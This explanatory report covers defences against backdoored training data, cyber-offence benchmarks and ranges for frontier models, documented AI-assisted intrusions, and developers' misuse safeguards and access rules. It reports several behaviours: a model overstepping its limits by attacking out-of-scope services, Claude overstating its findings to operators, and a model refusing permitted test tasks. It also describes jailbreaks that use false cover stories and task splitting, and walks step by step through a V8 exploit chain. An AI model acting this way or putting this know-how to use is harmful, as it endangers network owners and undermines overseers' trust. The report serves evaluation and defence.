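*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training examples before a model learns from them, to disrupt any that were poisoned to plant a backdoor. The paper argues for prevention because nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a backdoor learned in fine-tuning.

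### Signatures and records

An attacker with access to the developer's systems could replace the model itself instead of tampering with the training data. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap. The attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and puts it in place of the real weights. They recommend checksums and signatures as the most promising defence.

After each stage of training, a program would compute a checksum of the weights and sign it with a secret key. The next stage would check the signature before starting, and so would the servers that run the model for customers. An unsigned checksum wouldn't stop a deliberate attacker, who could change the weights and replace the checksum with a new one. The developer would have to protect the key, ideally by requiring two people to approve each use, since anyone who could sign alone could approve a poisoned model.

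Signatures can't detect poisoned training data, because a developer who unknowingly trains on it will sign the resulting weights and the signature will be valid.

Provenance records help against data poisoning, though mostly after the fact. They list which data went into each model, where it came from and when. If a code repository turns out to contain poisoned data, the developer can find every model that was trained on it and go back to a version saved before the bad data arrived. Without such records, the developer might have to distrust all its recent models. The records don't show which data is poisoned, so someone still has to discover the attack.

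Because a backdoor may get past all these checks, Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to monitor models in use and block harmful actions. For a coding model, this could mean reviewing its work as carefully as code from an outside contractor. The reviewer shouldn't be a copy of the same model, which might have the same backdoor.

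## Measuring how well models can attack computer systems

Developers and governments try to measure how much of a cyberattack a frontier model can carry out, partly to help them decide who should get access to it.

Suppose an attacker wants a retailer's customer database. They first have to find a flaw, perhaps in the program that runs the retailer's website. The flaw alone may only crash the program, so the attacker builds an exploit, which is an input or piece of code that uses the flaw to take control. This gives them one machine, probably not the one with the database. They then move through the network, collecting passwords and breaking into more machines, until they reach the database and copy it.

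### A test for each stage

Capture-the-flag challenges, which human hackers also play competitively, test one skill at a time. The model has to exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its challenges by difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

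Other benchmarks use real software. In *CyberGym* (2025), a model gets the code of an open-source program and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In ExploitGym, the model already has the triggering input and must turn it into a working exploit. The British and US governments used a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, to assess a Chinese model in July 2026, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

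Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can combine the stages of an attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains that this needs its own test because a model may do well at individual tasks but fail to carry them out in order or recover from its own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but a test that hides such failures would more likely overestimate it.

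Small error rates compound over a long attack. If a model has a 96% chance of completing each step and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 32 steps of an attack is 0.96³², or about 27%. At 98% per step, the chance is about 52%. A small improvement on isolated challenges can therefore nearly double a model's chance of finishing a long attack.

| Test | Main stage | What the model starts with | What it has to do |
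|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | One skill at a time | A small system with a weakness | Retrieve hidden text |
| CyberGym | Finding a flaw | Real code and a description of the flaw | Trigger the flaw |
| ExploitGym | Building an exploit | A real flaw and an input that triggers it | Run code it has no permission to run |
| The Last Ones (range) | Moving through a network to a goal | Access to a simulated company network | Steal data from a protected database |
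| Zero Energy (range) | All four | A machine with network access but no passwords for the company's systems | Recover an administrator's password hash |

### Turning a crash into a break-in

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real flaws. Of these, 520 came from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages) and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Each target contains a flag that the model can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A separate AI agent then checks that the model used the flaw it was given.

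In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was given five lines of JavaScript that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the normal version. The model worked out that V8 was treating an ordinary object as a string of text, and built an object that made V8 read past the end of its memory. It used the leaked data to find where things were stored in memory, then forged a fake string that let it read any address. Finally, it redirected one of the program's function calls to run the tool that prints the flag.

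The model did this with several of the browser's normal defences switched off. One of them moves code and data to random addresses so an attacker can't predict where they are. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences back on, GPT-5.4's exploit failed.

They gave every model two hours per flaw and then reran the successful attempts with the standard defences on.

| Model | Exploited the given flaw | Captured the flag by any route | Exploited the given flaw with defences on |
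|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The official score is the first column, which suits a software company that wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is. A criminal wouldn't care which flaw worked, and when any flaw counts, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were nearly equal, at 226 and 210. Sometimes a model found a more useful flaw near the one it was given, and occasionally it abandoned the given flaw as useless and searched the program for another. But the software versions were old, so a model may have learned about some of these flaws in training.

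The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Forty-five of Mythos Preview's exploits still worked against these protections, which engineers have spent decades developing.

A model can score low for reasons other than lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and in the logs it often gave up early after deciding that it couldn't exploit the flaw. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many, so the highest achievable score might be well below 898.

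The comparison between the two leading models is also not quite fair. Anthropic helped run Mythos Preview, which got an extra file of instructions, and a Claude model was the only judge of whether its exploits used the right flaw. In a check against 58 human verdicts, that judge wrongly accepted two exploits that used unrelated flaws, while the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes. The effect on the gap between the two models is probably small.

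### The Last Ones

AISI built The Last Ones to simulate an attack on a company's network after the attacker has got in. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the simulation has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, break into one machine after another, reverse-engineer a program, and finally copy sensitive data out of an internal database. It works through a simple agent program with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and can process up to 100 million tokens.

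In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new results in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure such differences well. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score three or lower about a quarter of the time, and six or higher about as often. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range based on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before, so this is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

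These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but said it couldn't be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The cyber time horizon

A range gives a result for one attack. To measure progress over several years, AISI uses a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes.

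AISI has a set of self-contained hacking tasks and measures each task's length by the time an expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. AISI gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

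In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster rate.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI wouldn't call this a new trend, for good reasons:

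- The two models might be an isolated jump.
- The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. To find the point where a model's success falls to 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model sometimes fails.
- For those six tasks, AISI has only a few timings of human experts.

Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models, but it makes the horizon a poor estimate of what someone could achieve with more tokens.

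The 4.7-month figure is fairly solid, since leaving out any single model only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from separate data on general software tasks, collected by the research non-profit METR. The similarity fits AISI's view, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy. If that is right, developers can't prevent a model from becoming good at hacking simply by leaving hacking out of its training.

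### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder ranges. It paused its riskiest cyber tests in the summer, after agents acted against real people during testing, and resumed most of its testing in October. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a range that took five months to design, build and secure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

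Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design of Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, its administrators use a dedicated workstation, and security software runs on its machines. The model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no login for the company's Windows systems. Its only instruction is to recover a password hash, a scrambled form of a password, for the research systems' built-in administrator account.

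In The Last Ones, AISI planted a route for the model to find. It didn't do so in Zero Energy, so nobody could be sure that a solution existed. A failure would have been hard to interpret, because the network might have been secure, but a success is more impressive.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
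| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence of reliability than three in ten, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret because "every completed run" leaves out any that stopped early. If the model had got stuck in those runs, the result overstates its success rate.

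The two models that succeeded formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The models also benefited from a misconfigured router, which AISI hadn't intended. It let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they didn't have to break into its outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how well the models get into a network than about what they can do inside one, although many real companies have misconfigured routers too.

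The network was unusual in other ways. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked recent security updates. Everything ran on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services. So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so we can't use them to compare those models with Anthropic's or Google's.

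### What happens when someone is watching

The most important thing missing from Zero Energy was a security team. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or shut the attacker out.

Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the attack and stopping it. GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 20% chance of finishing a median run of 15.4 hours before being stopped (0.9^15.4). GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours, would have about a 1% chance. Both models perform almost perfectly on an undefended network, but the faster one would be far more dangerous against defenders. If a model had evidence of monitoring, it might also take steps to avoid detection, which would probably slow it down.

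RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In its experiments, one model used progress another model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. A real attacker could do the same with a system whose owner had only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in. Testers therefore have to restore a target fully between runs, or the second model's score will include some of the first one's work.

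The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI says its results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' skill, since a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could all improve the results. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and in ExploitGym it kept finding exploits well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first 30 minutes. But the results don't set a minimum for how often attacks would succeed against a real company, where a security team might end an attack in the first hour.

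The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the range's design, made a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

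#### Testing without safeguards

AISI tested models with their cyber safeguards switched off, as did Wang and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues restored the default filters that OpenAI applies to GPT-5.5 for ordinary customers, the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit, 88% of them before the model had used any tools.

Turning the safeguards off is still the right choice for measuring capability, because safeguards can fail and someone who steals the weights can remove them. The results then show what the model could do for someone who had got past the safeguards. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168, so the $1,000 budget that RAND allows an amateur would pay for five, but the amateur would have difficulty getting an unrestricted copy.

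In one assessment, AISI's cyber tests showed a leading open-weight model trailing the frontier by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the current gap stays the same, anyone may be able to download a model with roughly GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills in the first half of 2027.

### The developers' thresholds

Developers decide in advance which abilities would call for stronger protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cyberattacks.

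A model counts as **High** if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real operations.

A model is **Critical** if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

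OpenAI first applied the High level in February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex, as a precaution. It didn't claim definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't rule that out. The rating therefore reflects OpenAI's uncertainty more than the model's measured skill. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. The Critical rating limits who may use Astra's full cyber abilities.

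Zero Energy provided independent evidence three months later. Its results fit the second definition of Critical fairly well, because the models were given only a goal and devised new techniques to attack the network. Whether that definition is fully met depends on whether a network with nobody defending it counts as hardened. The results don't show that Astra meets the first definition, which concerns many real critical systems.

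Anthropic relied less on a fixed threshold. Its 2025 safety policy had formal thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research, but it listed cyberattacks only as a danger that needed more investigation. Anthropic still withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. This approach lets a company respond to abilities it hasn't defined in advance, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has applied the same standard to the next model.

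Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the "critical capability level" if its help with high-impact cyberattacks would be enough to cause severe additional harm. DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold to give itself time to prepare. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a DeepMind paper, criticised existing tests as ad hoc and proposed examining every stage of an attack to see where defences would help most.

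OpenAI's and DeepMind's thresholds can give different results for the same model. A model that can automatically carry out an attack criminal gangs already find cheap and easy might meet OpenAI's definition of High but add little harm, because the gangs hardly need it. A model that can't complete any attack alone could fail every autonomous test and still meet DeepMind's threshold if it helps a moderately skilled hacker past the one step that always stopped them. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy is better evidence for OpenAI's threshold than for DeepMind's.

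All three companies grade their own models. A high grade brings extra safeguards and fewer customers, which gives a company a reason to understate what its model can do. But a high grade also advertises how powerful the model is. AISI's tests reduce the problem of self-grading, though AISI needs the developers' cooperation to test a model without its safeguards.

### Flaws in real software

Finding a flaw that nobody knew about is a different kind of evidence of a model's ability, because the model can't have memorised the answer and no tester planted the flaw.

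AI models now find zero-days, or previously unknown vulnerabilities, much more often. In 2025, AI agents searched 431 open-source projects for the CyberGym study and found 25 zero-days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands, some of them decades old. Anthropic started Project Glasswing so that software companies could use the model to find and fix such flaws before attackers could exploit them.

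The totals are hard to compare because Anthropic could afford far more computing power than a university team and was describing its own product. Interpreting a count also requires knowing how many reports turned out to be wrong, how many of the flaws were serious, and how much work people did to confirm them.

Finding a flaw is also only the first step in an attack. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the flaws it was given with defences off, and 5% with them on. At those rates, 1,000 new flaws would yield about 175 exploits against unprotected software and 50 against protected software. These figures are rough, because newly found flaws may be easier or harder to exploit than ExploitGym's. But 50 working exploits for unfixed flaws would be as large as the stock RAND warned about.

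Defenders can search the same code first. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for unsafe settings in its own cloud systems. Defenders have an advantage because they can access everything, including the source code and the settings. But a flaw stays dangerous until every user has installed the fix. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, which many can't do.

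### The warning about encryption

The NSA issued its warning about AI companies' discoveries on 2 December 2026, the day after AISI published the Zero Energy results. The companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption in use today, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. An official refused to name the companies. Neither the government nor the companies have disclosed which methods are affected, how much easier an attack has become or how much AI contributed to the discovery.

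Two days earlier, Anthropic had published its discovery of a way that quantum computers, which are still under development, could attack some of the newer encryption meant to resist them. Specialists consider that threat largely hypothetical for now. The official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

The NSA told the operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, they should also isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. This advice suggests the weakness is in the older methods that post-quantum encryption would replace, though no official has confirmed this. Outside experts mention 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography as one possibility. It protects much of the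 traffic on the internet, and they already expected quantum computers to threaten it.

In a joint statement with two other government bodies, the NSA also said that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Taken literally, this does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but further off. Either would fit with the NSA urging the owners of the most sensitive networks to act quickly while telling everyone else not to panic. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said that such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual".

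None of the benchmarks or ranges described above would have predicted such a discovery, because they test models on software and networks and need a recognisable sign of success, such as a flag or a password. A new mathematical attack on encryption would let an attacker read traffic or forge credentials without first breaking into a machine. It might also fit on a few pages, which would make it as hard to guard as any other research secret.

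Upgrading protects only data an organisation sends or stores afterwards, so it can't protect the encrypted data the NSA says adversaries have already collected.

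## Stopping cyber misuse while serving defenders

Testers who switch off a model's safeguards find out what it could do for an attacker. Developers can also see some of what attackers do with their models, because every request passes through their servers.

In the best-documented case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign and banned accounts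 as it found them.

### How GTG-1002 used Claude

The operators built a program that broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to several copies of Claude at once. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also said they worked for security firms and were testing defences, to get past Claude's training. Most of their hacking tools were standard open-source ones.

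| Stage | What the operators did | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Picked the organisations and gave Claude the cover story | Very little |
| Scouting | Almost nothing | Mapped networks and catalogued hundreds of services |
| Breaking in | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) | Found a flaw, then wrote, tested and used an exploit (1–4 hours) |
| Moving through the network | Approved access to especially sensitive systems | Collected passwords and tested where they worked |
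| Stealing data | Chose what to take (5–20 minutes) | Searched a database, created a hidden account and sorted the data by value (2–6 hours) |
| Keeping records | Nothing | Wrote notes that let other operators continue |

Claude often overstated its findings. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

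Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The company based this on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, but didn't explain the calculation. The times in the table come from its two worked examples, in which the operators accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the working time (2 minutes against an hour, or 20 minutes against six hours). The estimate must therefore include something besides these times, perhaps the work of choosing targets and starting each campaign.

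Some outside security researchers questioned how independent the attack was. Anthropic's argument from speed is weak, because several operations per second is too fast for a person typing but easy for an ordinary scanning script. The company also named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other security teams could have looked for in their own logs. The kind of work Claude did is better evidence, because a simple script can't read an unfamiliar database and judge which records a spy would want. The division of labour is therefore believable, but the percentage means little without a definition.

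### New abilities and faster old ones

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they aren't typical. It found no cyberattacks that used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it tried to infect their devices. Microsoft had described the hotel method in July, which independently supports some of this part of the account.

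A second set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. In another attack, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

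Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, set up what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Their AI agents worked around the clock, reverse-engineering security products, proposing possible flaws, writing exploits and testing them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Anthropic concluded that the attacks were familiar but their economics had changed. Most of the evidence fits this. People stole passwords and scanned for unpatched machines long before language models existed, and the three-hour takeover was an existing type of crime carried out faster.

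The self-repairing malware is harder to classify. Attackers have always altered malware after someone detected it, but each rewrite took skilled labour. If agents do the rewriting, attackers no longer need most of that labour, and defences that rely on recognising known malware become much less useful.

The exploit foundry comes closest to showing a new ability, because finding unknown flaws in security products used to be work for a few specialists. But the students weren't beginners. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive security at another. The case is good evidence that AI can make capable people much more productive, but weaker evidence that it can replace their expertise.

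Greater autonomy didn't always mean greater damage. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

### Why safeguards also hit defenders

Suppose someone gives a model the code of a hospital's appointment system and asks for any flaw that would let a stranger read patients' records. The hospital's programmer needs the answer to fix the flaw, while a thief needs the same answer to exploit it. Their requests may differ only in who is asking and whether they have permission, and the model usually can't check either.

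Having the model find flaws but refuse to write exploits doesn't solve the dual-use problem. A maintainer with hundreds of bug reports needs to know which flaws an attacker could really use, and a working exploit is the most convincing proof. Companies also pay testers to break into their live networks, so even a request to steal passwords can be legitimate.

Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. They relax the first two safeguards for people they have vetted.

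### Refusals and classifiers

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports figures that help separate the effect of training from the effect of external filters. They show how often models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, under the two kinds of access that OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red also provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

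| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customer | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference here, so the model's training must have blocked nearly all of these requests. One unusually blunt request asked for a complete Mac program that would decrypt a browser's cookies without triggering the normal permission prompt. OpenAI doesn't mention any attempts to trick the models, so the figures don't show how well trained refusals would hold up against a false story like GTG-1002's. A refusal also counts the same in these figures whether the person asking is a criminal or a professional tester, so at 1.5%, a defender with permission would fail to get help with 98.5% of these requests.

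Screening usually relies on safeguard classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that check requests and answers. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes certain cyber requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who use the model for unrelated tasks such as writing letters, so the share must be much higher for security staff.

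Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier then unlocks something in this margin rather than anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expects someone eventually will.

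The margin protects the public but burdens defenders, whose work falls in it most often. Anthropic later trained a new classifier against one jailbreak. The classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how often this happened, the figure a customer would most want to know.

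Even if a developer blocks 99% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times can expect about one to get through, so the developer also has to notice the blocked attempts.

### Accounts and identities

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it later analysed for cyber misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and investigators. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that about 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Nobody knows how many accounts Anthropic missed, so these figures don't show what share of misuse it detects.

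Anthropic found that technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous users from the rest. The better sign was orchestration, meaning how far a user had connected the model to tools and other agents to carry out an operation. This helps monitors because individual messages in the GTG-1002 campaign looked harmless, and it was sustained activity across thousands of connected messages that eventually exposed the group.

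The developer has to keep customers' data to find such patterns. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Fable 5 and said that this caused real problems with its customers. A law firm or hospital may not want an AI company to hold its data for a month, even for a good reason.

Stolen API keys make monitoring much harder. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media in spring 2026 ran the campaign for a month entirely on other people's keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The keys' owners paid for the attack traffic, which was mixed with their normal traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates also found AI keys in a victim's network and used one for about three weeks. In such cases, banning the account cuts off the victim, while the attacker can move to another stolen key.

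Daybreak therefore requires applicants to verify their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring. Since September 2026, individual members have also had to use hardware security keys, which help protect against account theft but not against dishonest applicants.

A dishonest applicant could have a record that impresses reviewers. One of the students in the exploit foundry had experience at a real security company. A hacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies he was extorting. Checks still make access harder to get, and there is some evidence that restricting access can keep attackers out. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model, including attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, and failed every time.

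### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 but gave it to around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026). In June it released one underlying model as two products. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had strict safeguards, while a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company kept this arrangement in September, when it sold Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

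OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month but held back its strongest cyber functions. Ordinary users could ask for defensive help such as secure code review, but OpenAI blocked requests to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of "alpha testers" got the full abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI wouldn't name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model helped defenders without adding too much risk.

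By the end of November, Blue membership still wasn't enough to unlock Astra. OpenAI listed the following rules on its help page.

| Model | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
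| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

In OpenAI's RemoteExploitBench test, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

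Anthropic's short list is easier to supervise, but it leaves out most of the people who defend networks. OpenAI's programme has thousands of members, so it helps more defenders but also gives attackers more accounts to steal. OpenAI reduces some of the risk by restricting members to internal use of Daybreak, so a security firm can't resell access or build it into a product for customers.

Vetting users also doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within the approved scope. In OpenAI's tests without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber avoided services outside that scope 94.49% of the time. In the other tests, about one in 18, it attacked something it shouldn't have, so an honest tester using it could have broken into a stranger's server by accident. GPT-6 Cyber avoided out-of-scope services 99.93% of the time.

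### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those inside the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

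The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had described a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, but only verbally. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later said the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had used this method to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw.

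Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that applying that standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreak. Anthropic tested other models on the same code, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

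This shows that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new. It doesn't fully settle whether the same wording, used on harder code, would have drawn out abilities that Haiku lacks. The government had reason to worry about that, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic answers that the technique reached only the safety margin. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it considerably weakens the case for the directive, but it comes from Anthropic, and the government has given much less of its side.

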